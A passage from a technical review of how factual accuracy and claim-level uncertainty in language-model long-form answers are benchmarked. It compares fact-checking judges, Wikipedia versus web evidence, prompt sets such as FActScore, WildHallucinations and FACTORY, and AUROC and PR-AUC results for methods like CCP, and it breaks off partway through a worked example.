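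Godbole and Jia also used the judges to compare pairs of systems. Conclusions were wrong for 26% of pairs with GPT-4 Turbo and 20% with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. In each error, a judge either showed a significant difference where the human labels had none or missed one that the human labels had. No judge reversed the direction of a significant difference.

Amatya and colleagues found similar problems while reproducing five published methods for training models to be more factual. They applied all five to Llama 3.1 8B and found no substantial improvement over the original model. They conclude that the choice of evidence, the choice of judge and the number of facts expected in a full answer each affect the results more than any of the training methods does.

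Their figures support a weaker conclusion about the judge. They tested this only on short answers, which a judge compares with a reference answer. Again, the individual labels changed much more than the average. Replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b changed up to a third of the labels on one question set, TruthfulQA, but raised the original model's measured accuracy only from 41.6% to 46.6%. Two of the training methods had lowered accuracy by 18 and 25 points, and those large drops appeared with both judges.

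VeriScore gives credit for true statements that don't answer the question. One model was asked for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez. It had no information about him and described what garden designers do, and VeriScore accepted those claims. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision, the share of claims counted as correct, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on more general questions. These reductions are probably too large, because the annotators agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals. An irrelevant claim can still be true or false, so there is less reason to remove it from a benchmark for confidence scores than from a measure of how useful an answer is.

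When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Some differences between two sets of results may therefore come from which claims were extracted rather than how they were labeled.

The choice of evidence had the clearest effect. Amatya and colleagues used the same judge to check the same biography claims against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia page. Switching to Wikipedia lowered the original model's precision from 35.1% to 14.0% and changed the labels of 27% of its claims. By comparison, no training method had moved precision by more than about 7 points among the models that wrote full biographies. The switch also changed the ranking, moving one method from slightly below the original model to significantly above it. Nearly every claim that the Wikipedia page supported also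 had support on the web, but the page supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. Most of the drop therefore comes from claims that have support elsewhere but not on the person's own page.

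## Prompt sets and their dependence on Wikipedia

Wikipedia pages leave out more true claims about some subjects than about others. Researchers choose the subjects through a prompt set, a list of names or questions that each new model writes its own texts about. Some sets list people with Wikipedia pages, some cover topics that researchers picked, and others come from people's conversations with chatbots.

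### Biographies

Min and colleagues released two lists of people with FActScore: 183 whose biographies freelancers labelled, and another 500 without human labels. Both come from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and include only people with a Wikipedia page. They sorted the candidates into five levels of fame and four regions, then drew equally from the 20 combinations. They measured fame by mentions in Wikipedia or views of the person's page, whichever number is larger. The lowest level is below 100 and the highest starts at 100,000, so the lists include many obscure people. Every prompt is "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name.

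FActScore uses biographies because its method works only if people can agree on whether the source supports a claim, and if the source doesn't contradict itself. Dates, jobs and awards meet the first condition better than advice or opinion does. A biography also has one subject with one article, so the checker knows where to look. Disagreements between freelancers were uncommon, but when two did disagree about a claim, it was open to interpretation in about 70% of cases. One such claim was that Chadwick Boseman "was a producer," when he had produced a single music video.

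The lists are also cheap to use, because a fairly small sample gives a stable ranking of models by accuracy. Min and colleagues repeatedly drew 40, 100 or 200 of the 500 people at random, and the order of the 12 models and the human-written biographies mostly stayed the same. (Uncertainty methods often differ by less than 0.01 in AUROC, so comparing them takes more data.)

Researchers still use both lists. *SeSE* (2025) takes names from the list of 500 to test DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) includes the 183 among its five benchmarks. *SpanUQ* (2026) follows the same procedure with 2,000 new names. Its least popular group, 30% of the total, has fewer than 10,000 page views a month, a much looser standard of obscurity than Min and colleagues' lowest level.

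Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, built a larger list, Bio-NQ, from real Google searches. They consider its 8,541 people representative of the public figures that users might ask a chatbot about. They also used biographies because Wikidata records attributes such as a person's sex, which let them sort the people into 77 overlapping groups and check the confidence scores in each.

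Calibration results can depend heavily on who is on the list. Liu and Wu had Llama 2 7B write the biographies, scored each claim by how often it recurred in other samples, and adjusted the scores with a standard calibration method. The average squared gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.00022 across everyone (a typical gap of about 1.5 percentage points) and 0.058 in the worst group (about 24 points). The worst group looks bad partly by chance, since it is the worst of 77, but much of the problem was real. When Liu and Wu gave the calibration method information about the groups, the worst gap on people it had not seen fell to about 8 points.

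### Open topics and real questions

LongFact, which Wei and colleagues released alongside SAFE in 2024, has 2,280 prompts on 38 subjects. People picked the subjects and a language model wrote the prompts, such as a request for an overview of the International Monetary Fund. SAFE checks claims against Google results, so no prompt needs a matching Wikipedia article. Other researchers have kept biographies and added other categories. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses 300 texts in each of eight categories, including cities, films, inventions and landmarks, and takes its labels from GPT-4o.

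*WILDHALLUCINATIONS* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) instead takes its subjects from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between users and chatbots. One language model picked out proper names from the users' messages, and a second confirmed them and removed names with several meanings. The researchers then searched Google for each name, saved the usable pages among the top ten results, and dropped any name that had none. This left 7,919 subjects, ranging from Nigeria and Crohn's disease to a driving school and a podcast, with about six saved pages each. For each subject, the researchers prompt the model being tested to say in a paragraph what it knows.

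FactBench keeps users' questions as they wrote them. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues took 294,333 different opening prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chatbot conversations, and narrowed them down in several steps:

1. They grouped the prompts by topic and discarded the 48.5% that fitted no group.
2. A language model kept those whose answers a web search could verify, about 70,000 prompts.
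3. Two models rated each prompt for clarity, general interest and similar qualities, which left 4,200.
4. VERIFY, their fact-checker, scored the answers in the original conversations, and they kept the 1,000 prompts whose answers had the most unsupported and undecidable claims for their length.

Travel itineraries are the most common topic, at 8.9%, followed by medical questions and recipes. FactBench doesn't require a Wikipedia page, but it also leans towards familiar subjects because the first and third steps remove requests that interest only a few people. The fourth step chooses the prompts with the highest scores, but a prompt can score highly either because the model made many mistakes or because VERIFY failed to confirm many true claims.

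### Prompts that people checked

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FACTORY*, found faults in both LongFact and FactBench. One LongFact prompt asks who Emilia Chico is, but there is too little public information to answer it. Another asks about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494, before the United States existed. In FactBench's hard section, 16% of the prompts contain words such as "best" or "top," which suggests that they ask for opinions. This test is rough, but the examples are convincing, such as a prompt that asks for the strongest countries in the computer game *Civilization 5*.

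To build FACTORY, Chen and colleagues used Wikipedia titles as search terms in a large collection of documents and had language models write questions from the results. They removed questions that the models couldn't answer from the documents. They also removed easy questions, for which VeriScore rated at least 60% of the claims in the Llama models' answers as supported. Then 39 people reviewed the remaining prompts, spending about five minutes on each. They checked that each prompt asked for facts, made sense without further context, had an answer in trustworthy public sources, and would have the same answer later. They rejected or edited about 20% of the prompts, and 10,156 remained.

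The prompts are longer and more specific than LongFact's. One asks what challenges the football coach Benni McCarthy faced in his first seasons at Cape Town City and how the team did in league and cup competitions. A hard section contains 421 prompts on which only about half of the claims made by Claude and GPT models were supported.

Chen and colleagues then had people judge claims from six models, all of which had access to retrieved documents. The annotators searched the web and found support for over 90% of most models' claims on LongFact, about 85% on FactBench's hard section, 75% on FACTORY and 60% on FACTORY's hard section.

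Some of the remaining 40% of claims in the hard section may be true, especially when a prompt asks for details that few websites record, although the 40% is sometimes described as an error rate, including in the summary of *FACTORY*. The selection also depended on Claude and GPT models doing badly, so the hard section may understate how well those two do relative to the other four. The hard section is still useful for testing uncertainty methods, because about 400 of every 1,000 claims would lack support, compared with about 100 of every 1,000 from LongFact.

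| Prompt set | Size | Source of the subjects | Connection with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies | 183 labelled and 500 unlabelled people | Wikidata, balanced by fame and region | every person has a page |
| Bio-NQ | 8,541 people | Google searches | people matched to Wikidata |
| LongFact | 2,280 prompts | 38 chosen subjects, questions by a language model | none required |
| WildHallucinations | 7,919 names | WildChat conversations | 52% have no page |
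| FactBench | 1,000 prompts | LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations | none required |
| FACTORY | 10,156 prompts, 421 of them hard | documents found with Wikipedia titles | titles used as a starting point |

### What the Wikipedia requirement changes

Relying on Wikipedia most clearly affects which subjects a benchmark includes. All the names in WildHallucinations came from real conversations, but more than half have no Wikipedia page among their saved sources. Zhao and colleagues report, from a preliminary look, that Wikipedia covers science and history best and newer or more specialised subjects less well. Balancing a Wikipedia-based list by fame, as Min and colleagues did, adds obscure people but can't add anyone without a page.

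Developers commonly train language models on Wikipedia, so when a benchmark requires each prompt's subject to have a Wikipedia page, the article that decides a label was often in the model's training data. If an article gives the wrong year for an award, a model that memorised the article will repeat the year confidently, and the checker will mark the claim as supported. The benchmark then rewards a method for recognising what the model learned from Wikipedia, even when it is false. The size of this effect is hard to measure because developers rarely publish their training data.

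Fatahi Bayat and colleagues raise a related concern that fixed test sets leak into the training data of later models. Leakage probably matters less for these prompt sets than for a benchmark that includes answers, since they contain only names or questions. But a developer could still train a model to do well on the 500 people commonly used as prompts.

The third effect is that true claims missing from the article are labeled false. Choosing subjects with long articles can reduce this problem, since a long article should omit fewer true facts. Bouchard and colleagues did this for FactScore-STEM-Geo, a set of 400 prompts covering the 100 subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles in each of four categories (chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains). But the set provides little evidence about poorly documented subjects, where, as Bouchard and colleagues acknowledge, models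 are more likely to make things up and a warning is more useful.

### Subjects with and without a page

Zhao and colleagues used WildHallucinations to compare subjects that have a Wikipedia page with subjects that don't. They counted an answer as correct only if the saved web pages supported every claim in it, and counted refusals as failures. All eight models in the comparison scored lower on subjects without a page, including the Command R models, even though these could search the web while writing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the highest scores overall, and their scores fell the most.

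The most natural explanation is that models have learned less about these subjects and make more mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found a similar decline for rarer names among models that didn't search the web. Refusals probably explain little of the drop for the GPT models, which answered more than 95% of the prompts. Weaker evidence could explain more of it, because subjects without a Wikipedia page may have less written about them anywhere, and a checker with less evidence will reject more true claims.

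Under this scoring rule, a single wrongly rejected claim fails the whole answer. GPT-4o's answers had about 27 claims each. If the checker wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, independently of one another, 76% of completely accurate answers of that length pass. At 3%, only 44% pass. A small difference in the quality of the evidence could therefore look like a large difference in models' factual accuracy. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the rejected claims for 50 subjects and found that between 19% and 27% were not actual mistakes, depending on the model. They give no separate figures for subjects with and without a page, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

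They also report the percentage of claims that the saved pages supported in the five largest domains. These scores combine subjects with and without Wikipedia pages and leave out refusals.

| Model | People | Culture | Geography | Computing | Finance | Prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94.4 | 93.8 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 88.2 | 94.6 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 91.1 | 5% |
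| GPT-3.5 | 80.1 | 92.6 | 92.2 | 91.8 | 89.4 | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.5 | 88.7 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 86.2 | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 81.6 | 1% |

People were the hardest domain for 13 of the 15 models tested. The exceptions were Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus, two of the models that refused most often. People also separated the models most clearly, with 36 points between the best and worst models, compared with 9 points on geography. Biographies are therefore a harder test than other topics, at least for these models from 2023 and 2024, so an error rate measured on biographies will usually be too high for questions about places or software.

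Refusals also change which prompts count toward a model's score. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest share of supported claims overall, at 93.4% against GPT-4o's 92.3%. On the 5,891 subjects that all five leading models answered, GPT-4o led with 95.1% against 93.7%. Claim-level benchmarks have the same problem because a refusal contains no claims to score. Two models given the same list of names may contribute claims about different people, with the model that refuses more often leaving out the subjects it has the least information about.

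### Why newer work keeps the restriction

Prompt sets without a Wikipedia requirement have been available since 2024, but researchers often add the requirement back. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) test uncertainty methods on 50 people from FActScore and 50 LongFact subjects. They hand-picked LongFact subjects that have their own Wikipedia articles and had GPT-4o label the claims against the articles. Their stated reason is "consistency and reproducibility." *SeSE* does something similar with PopQA, a set of short questions that includes many little-known subjects. It uses the subjects as prompts for longer texts and checks the claims against the matching Wikipedia pages.

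There are good reasons to check claims against a saved Wikipedia article. It provides the same evidence on every run and is free to retrieve, and a person who doubts a label can read the whole page. By contrast, the human judgements for *FACTORY* took about 12 minutes per sentence, or about 480 hours for 100 sentences from each of six models on each of four prompt sets.

Using the same kind of evidence for both sets also makes them easier to compare. If Fan and colleagues had checked the biographies against Wikipedia and the LongFact answers against Google, any difference between the results could have come from the evidence rather than the topics.

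Using the wider web as a source also introduces errors. Zhao and colleagues examined 119 rejected claims from the Command R models and found that about 18% involved web pages that contradicted each other. For example, one page gave a Microsoft researcher's title as deputy managing director, and another gave it as assistant managing director. A single Wikipedia article probably contains fewer contradictions than ten unrelated pages.

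Like Wikipedia, WildHallucinations comes with a saved collection of pages, so researchers can repeat a test on it without running new searches. Wikipedia's remaining advantages are that its articles are tidier and easier for a person to check, but relying on it leaves out half of the subjects that users mention.

The choice also depends on what a benchmark is for. A team developing a new method may reasonably want clean labels first, even if they cover only a narrow range of subjects. A company deciding whether to show confidence scores to its users needs results on the questions those users ask.

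### Whether rankings carry over

Fan and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods on both of their sets. Their own method, which asks the model separate questions about each claim and looks for contradictions, had the highest average AUROC on both, with 0.864 on biographies and 0.740 on LongFact. Methods that compare several sampled answers also did much better than the three based on token probabilities. The order of those three reversed between the sets, with claim-conditioned probability best on biographies (0.651) and worst on LongFact (0.533). The reversal may not mean much, because all three were close to chance on LongFact.

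Bouchard and colleagues found similar results. For all five models, comparing claims with fresh answers worked better than asking the model questions about the claims, on both biographies and FactScore-STEM-Geo. Each model's best AUROC fell from 0.73–0.80 on biographies to 0.67–0.72 on FactScore-STEM-Geo. The ranking of methods changed more when they averaged claim scores to rate whole answers, and the graph-based methods that had led on biographies were rarely competitive on FactScore-STEM-Geo. Large differences between types of method therefore seem to hold on other well-documented topics, while small ones often don't.

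The lower AUROC on the second set may partly reflect the mix of famous and obscure people in the biographies, so it doesn't necessarily mean that claims about mountains and nerves are harder to judge. In Min and colleagues' data, the share of ChatGPT's claims that were supported fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. A method could give every claim about the first group the same high confidence and every claim about the second the same low confidence. With equal numbers of claims from the two groups, its AUROC would be 0.82, although it can't tell a right claim from a wrong one within any biography. On subjects that a model knows equally well, the same method would score 0.5. FactScore-STEM-Geo is probably closer to this second case because it includes only the longest articles in each category.

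Both comparisons used only subjects with Wikipedia articles, so neither tests whether the rankings hold for subjects without them. Some uncertainty research does use WildHallucinations. *LoVeC* (2025) uses 80% of the dataset's subjects to train models to state their confidence, then tests them on a held-out 10% and on other sets. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) measures how closely different confidence methods agree on biographies, LongFact and WildHallucinations, but agreement doesn't show which method is right more often.

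A direct test would be to run the same methods on WildHallucinations and rank them separately for subjects with and without a Wikipedia page. If the rankings differed, people would still need to check a sample of labels from each group, because having less evidence about subjects without a page could cause labeling errors that change the ranking even if the methods worked equally well on both groups.

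## Benchmarks of claim-level uncertainty and the rankings they give

A benchmark combines a prompt set with texts, correctness labels and the scores of several methods on them. Fadeeva and colleagues built the first one for claims in 2024, and later benchmarks changed the labels, the languages or how the text is divided. They also introduced claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which has ranked first in most later comparisons of methods based on token probabilities. How far to trust that ranking depends on how many wrong claims were scored and on which claims the AUROC compares.

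### A hundred famous people

Fadeeva and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list the most famous people since 1900 and used the names in their 100 English prompts. They limited each biography to 256 tokens and deleted the last sentence if it was unfinished. They then dropped the unmatched claims and labelled the rest with FActScore, which marked about 1,100 claims as wrong for Mistral 7b and about 220 for Jais 13b.

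They compared five methods:

- CCP takes the probability of all the words that mean the same as the one the model wrote, divides it by the probability of all the words that would make the same kind of claim, and multiplies the results across the claim.
- Maximum probability multiplies the plain probabilities of the claim's words.
- Perplexity averages those probabilities on a logarithmic scale, so a long claim doesn't score badly just for being long.
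- Token entropy takes the highest entropy at any point in the claim.
- P(True) asks the model whether the claim is true and uses the probability of the answer "True."

With FActScore's labels, CCP had the highest AUROC for all four models: 0.66 for Mistral and Vicuna, 0.71 for Jais and 0.58 for GPT-3.5-turbo. It beat the second-best method by 0.04 to 0.07. That method was token entropy for Mistral, P(True) for Vicuna, and maximum probability for Jais and GPT-3.5-turbo. CCP may have done worst on GPT-3.5-turbo because OpenAI's interface provided only five alternatives for each token, and CCP normally uses ten.

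Every method scored better on the first two sentences of a biography than on the whole text. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that models start with easy, well-known facts and move on to less reliable ones. Text length may therefore affect the AUROC, so scores from short-answer benchmarks may not be comparable with scores from biographies.

### What 100 hand-checked claims can settle

To test FActScore's labels, two annotators checked 100 of Vicuna's claims against Wikipedia. The labels matched the annotators' on 77.2%. The table gives each method's AUROC on the 100 claims under both sets of labels, and on all 3,617 of Vicuna's claims under FActScore's labels.

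| Method | 100 claims, human labels | 100 claims, FActScore labels | 3,617 claims, FActScore labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Token entropy | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Maximum probability | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| FActScore | 0.72 | – | – |

Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that the automatic benchmark can adequately evaluate uncertainty scores. CCP comes first in every column, but the sample is too small to support much more than that. The annotators rejected about 30 claims. With 30 wrong and 70 correct claims, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.05 by a standard approximation. The methods all scored the same claims, so they share some sampling error, which cancels when we compare two methods. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between two AUROCs is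 also about 0.05.

By that standard, CCP's lead of 0.13 over perplexity under human labels is unlikely to be due to chance, and its lead of 0.09 over token entropy is weaker evidence of a real difference. The other four methods are within 0.04 of each other, so their order is not meaningful. The small rise in every score under human labels is not meaningful either, because all five rises come from the same few claims on which the labels differ.

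The last two columns show how much scores depend on the choice of claims. Both use FActScore's labels, but the sample happened to be easier than the full set, so CCP drops from 0.74 on the sample to 0.66 on the full set, and the other methods drop by 0.04 to 0.06.

FActScore's AUROC of 0.72 measures how well its labels predict the annotators' labels. For a yes-or-no label, AUROC is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. Together with the accuracy of 77.2%, this implies that FActScore accepted about 85% of the claims the annotators labeled supported and rejected only about 59% of the others. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that CCP scored 0.06 higher without looking anything up. That gap could easily be chance here, and a method with graded scores has an advantage over one with only two values. Still, the sample gives no evidence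 that FActScore, which was meant to evaluate CCP, was better than CCP at finding false claims.

The human labels in other languages give CCP some further support. It came first on Chinese claims from Yi 6b, Arabic claims from Jais and GPT-4, and Russian claims from Vikhr. Its lead was 0.05 for Jais and Vikhr but only 0.01 for the other two. People rejected only about 15 of the 200 claims in GPT-4's Arabic set, too few to rank the methods. The eight sets together are stronger evidence than any one of them, because a method no better than the other four would rarely come first on all eight.

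### LM-Polygraph changes the labeller

Vashurin and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Fadeeva's, made the biography test one of the standard tasks in LM-Polygraph, a software library of uncertainty methods. They kept the 100 famous people, the 256-token limit and the splitting by GPT-4, but replaced FActScore with GPT-4, which reasons step by step and then labels each claim supported, unsupported or unknown. They discarded the unknown claims, which were at most 8% of claims. GPT-4 doesn't need an English Wikipedia page to label claims, so the same procedure works in Arabic, Russian and Chinese.

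| Model and language | Claims | Labelled unsupported | CCP | Maximum probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 2,499 | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Jais 13B, English | 1,100 | 16.7% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 1,031 | 17.4% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 3,104 | 58.6% | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Yi 6B, Chinese | 2,703 | 20.0% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

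CCP again has the highest AUROC everywhere except in Chinese, where P(True) ties with it. The two also scored almost the same on Yi's claims in the 2024 test (0.64 and 0.63 under human labels), so the tie probably comes from the model rather than the labels. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that Yi's fine-tuning made it better at judging its own answers. One method, which compares each token's probability with and without the prompt, did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.44 and 0.45 in English and 0.39 in Russian.

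CCP's score for Mistral rose from 0.66 in the first benchmark to 0.74 in this one, while its score for Jais in English fell from 0.71 to 0.68. The texts, the claims and the labeller all differed between the benchmarks, so we can't attribute either change to better labels.

Human annotators checked a sample of GPT-4's labels in each language. They agreed with its labels on 98% of 97 English claims, well above FActScore's 77%, and on 89% of claims in the other three languages. The English figure reflects two errors in a sample with only 16 false claims. The prompts also suit GPT-4 unusually well as a labeller, because it chose the people in them for being famous. It probably learned a lot about them in training, and could be much less accurate on little-known people.

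The Russian figures are inconsistent. In the hand-checked sample, 15.6% of claims were false, while GPT-4 labelled 58.6% of the full Russian set unsupported. A labeller that is right 89% of the time could mark at most about 27% of such a sample as unsupported. Either the sample was very different from the rest of the Russian claims or one of the percentages is wrong. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the Russian row is weak evidence about any of the methods.

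### Why PR-AUC doesn't travel between models

Both benchmarks also report PR-AUC with unsupported claims as the positive class. The next table compares CCP's results on six sets of claims.

| Claims | Share labelled wrong | CCP's AUROC | CCP's PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2024 | 0.106 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Jais, English, 2024 | 0.157 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Vicuna, 2024 | 0.218 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
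| Mistral, 2024 | 0.289 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Mistral, LM-Polygraph | 0.205 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Vikhr, Russian, LM-Polygraph | 0.586 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

CCP separates right from wrong equally well for Vicuna and Mistral in the 2024 data, with an AUROC of 0.66 for both, yet its PR-AUC is 0.24 for one and 0.34 for the other. Jais and Mistral have almost the same PR-AUC although CCP works better on Jais. The reason is that precision depends on how many wrong claims there are to find. If a method flags a share r of the wrong claims and a share f of the correct ones, and a share e of all claims is wrong, then

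precision = e·r / (e·r + (1 − e)·f).

A method that always flags half of the wrong claims and a fifth of the correct ones would have a precision of 23% on GPT-3.5-turbo's claims, 50% on Mistral's in the 2024 data and 78% on Vikhr's, even though it distinguishes wrong claims from correct ones equally well in all three cases.

Different ways of adjusting PR-AUC for the chance level can disagree, so adjusting doesn't make the scores comparable across models. In the LM-Polygraph data, CCP's PR-AUC is 2.2 times the chance level for Mistral and 1.4 times for Vikhr, which makes CCP look better on Mistral. But CCP covers 32% of the distance from chance to a perfect score for Mistral and 52% for Vikhr, which makes it look better on Vikhr.

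PR-AUC is still useful for comparing methods on a single set of claims, where the chance level is the same for all of them, and it can show a weakness that AUROC does not. On Vicuna's claims in the 2024 data, CCP's four competitors had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.61, which is better than chance, but PR-AUCs between 0.17 and 0.21, slightly below the chance level of 0.22. This can happen when a method ranks most claims sensibly, but the few it scores as most uncertain, which a reader would check first, are often correct.

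PR-AUC also depends on which class is the target. Bouchard and colleagues report PR-AUCs around 0.9 for biographies, far above anything in the table. Their target appears to be correct claims, since none of their figures falls below the share of correct claims. Their simplest sampling method had a PR-AUC of 0.90 for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, but its AUROC was 0.79 for Gemini and 0.72 for GPT-4o. The PR-AUCs matched despite this difference because GPT-4o made fewer mistakes, which raised its chance-level PR-AUC.

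### MUCH

Dentan and colleagues released MUCH, a set of fixed texts and stored token scores. It contains 4,873 answers with 20,751 labelled claims in English, French, Spanish and German. The questions come from Mu-SHROOM, a public competition on detecting hallucinations that links each question to a Wikipedia page containing the answer. Four small models, instructed to be very concise, answered each question twice, at different levels of randomness.

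A short program, rather than a language model, splits the answers into claims. It starts a new claim at each punctuation mark or stopword (a common word such as "the" or "was"), and several of these in a row count as one break. The answer "The first Carolingian king was Clovis" becomes "The first Carolingian king" and "was Clovis." Splitting the whole dataset takes six seconds, and every claim matches its tokens.

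GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled the fragments separately, using the page's summary box and the three passages most similar to the question. Their instructions, which the human annotators also received, contain several rules that affect the results:

- A claim that can't be verified counts as wrong.
- A refusal to answer counts as correct.
- Details about a wrong answer count as wrong too, such as the birth date of a person who isn't the one in question.
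- The words around an error stay correct, so only "Clovis" is at fault in the example. (He belonged to the earlier Merovingian dynasty.)

The last rule probably makes the benchmark easier. A fragment such as "The first Carolingian king" mostly repeats the question, so the model gives it a high probability and the labellers mark it correct. Every method can easily rank such fragments above wrong answers.

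Dentan and colleagues kept an answer only if the two GPT models agreed on every claim in it. This filter, together with seven deletions for technical reasons, removed 24% of the answers but 39% of the claims, because the removed answers were longer, with about 8.5 claims each compared with 4.3 for the answers that stayed. Any rule that requires complete agreement tends to remove longer answers. If two labellers have a 95% chance of agreeing on each claim, independently of the other claims, the rule keeps an answer of four claims 81% of the time and a biography of 30 claims only 21% of the time.

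The filter left cleaner labels. Cohen's kappa between two people labelling the same claims rose from 0.80 to 0.92, and the automatic labels agreed with those two people at 0.82 and 0.85. But the rise in agreement between people shows that the filter removed claims that were hard to judge as well as wrong labels, so a method's score on MUCH is little evidence of how it handles disputed claims. The answers are also so short that MUCH tests methods on single facts with a few words around them more than on long texts.

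| Method | AUROC | PR-AUC | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.772 | 0.639 | 124% |
| SAR | 0.746 | 0.603 | 22% |
| Token entropy | 0.737 | 0.591 | 0.5% |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.732 | 0.582 | 0.5% |
| Token likelihood | 0.732 | 0.574 | 0.5% |

The last column compares scoring time with the time the models took to write the answers. SAR weights each token by how much the meaning depends on it. Token likelihood uses the probability of the token the model chose, and maximum likelihood uses the probability of the most likely token at the same point.

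This is the most independent evidence for CCP, because a different team tested it on different models, questions and labels. The standard error of these AUROCs would be about 0.004 if all the claims were independent, but it is larger because the claims come from only about 800 questions, with up to eight answers each. CCP's lead of 0.026 over SAR still looks real, but the difference between token entropy and the two likelihood methods could be noise.

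It is less clear that CCP's lead justifies the extra computation. CCP more than doubles the computing time and gains 0.035 over token entropy, which adds almost none. It is also far from reliable. If we accept false alarms on 10% of the correct claims, CCP catches 48% of the wrong ones. If we require 80% of its flags to be right, it catches 23.5%. Part of the problem is that CCP, like SAR, relies on a second model, trained mainly on English, to judge whether two phrases mean the same, and both methods did poorly in Spanish.

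### Methods that compare several answers

None of these three benchmarks tests claims against freshly sampled answers, but the 2026 study by Bouchard and colleagues does. It compares sampling methods with each other and leaves out token probabilities at the claim level. Five models each wrote biographies of the 500 people on FActScore's unlabelled list, then gave ten more answers to every prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the texts into claims, removed the subjective ones and labelled the rest against the matching Wikipedia articles. The table gives the best AUROC in each family of methods.

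| Family | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against fresh answers | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.724 | 0.791 |
| Graph of claims and answers | 0.800 | 0.759 | 0.783 | 0.727 | 0.794 |
| Questions about the claim | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.623 | 0.618 | 0.634 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

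The first family uses a small language model to estimate the probability that each fresh answer implies the claim, then averages these probabilities. The second comes from *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, in which Jiang, Ruan and colleagues draw a network with a line joining each claim to every answer that contains it, and score a claim by how central it is. The simplest measure of centrality is the number of lines a claim has, which equals the number of answers that agree with it. A more elaborate measure, closeness, is higher when fewer steps separate the claim from everything else in the network. Jiang and colleagues found that closeness improved PR-AUC by an average of 6.8% over earlier methods on GPT-4 and similar models.

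Most of that advantage disappears in the newer study. The graph methods lead on biographies by 0.003 to 0.009 in AUROC, but the simple comparison has the best PR-AUC in all ten combinations of model and prompt set. The AUROC lead is also partly due to selection, because the table compares the best of five graph measures with the best of three simple ones. One possible reason for the change is that Jiang and colleagues recorded a yes or no for each answer. With ten answers, a count of agreements can take only 11 values, so many claims tie, and closeness helps to break the ties. Bouchard and colleagues average probabilities, which seldom tie. They recommend the simple method, which needs about 11 extra model calls per response, compared with 31 for the graphs. Five fresh answers did nearly as well as ten.

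The difference of more than 0.1 between these two families and the question-based methods is much more reliable, since each figure is based on thousands of claims. It also matters in practice. When Bouchard and colleagues discarded the half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims with the lowest confidence scores, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash graded its own biographies here, so the team checked for favouritism by having GPT-4o regrade 400 claims from each of four models. The two graders agreed on 89% to 92% of claims and disagreed no more often on Gemini's text than on GPT-4o's, which makes favouritism unlikely. The labels may still be wrong, since both graders may misread an article in the same way, and a disagreement rate of 8% to 11% is large compared with a lead of 0.003.

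The scores of 0.79 for sampling and 0.66 for CCP in these tables can't be compared directly, because the models, people and labels all differ. Fan and colleagues (see the discussion of prompt sets) ran both kinds of method on the same claims, and sampling performed clearly better.

### Pooled and within-response AUROC

The list of people also matters because the main AUROCs in these benchmarks appear to be pooled. A pooled AUROC compares every correct claim with every wrong one, including claims from different texts. Within-response AUROC compares only claims from the same text, and it can rank methods in the opposite order.

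Suppose a model writes four claims about a famous person, three of them correct, and four about an obscure person, only one of them correct.

| Claim | Label | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous person, 1 | correct | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Famous person, 2 | correct | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Famous person, 3 | correct | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Famous person, 4 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Obscure person, 1 | correct | 0.40 | 0.75 |
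| Obscure person, 2 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Obscure person, 3 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Obscure person, 4 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.55 |

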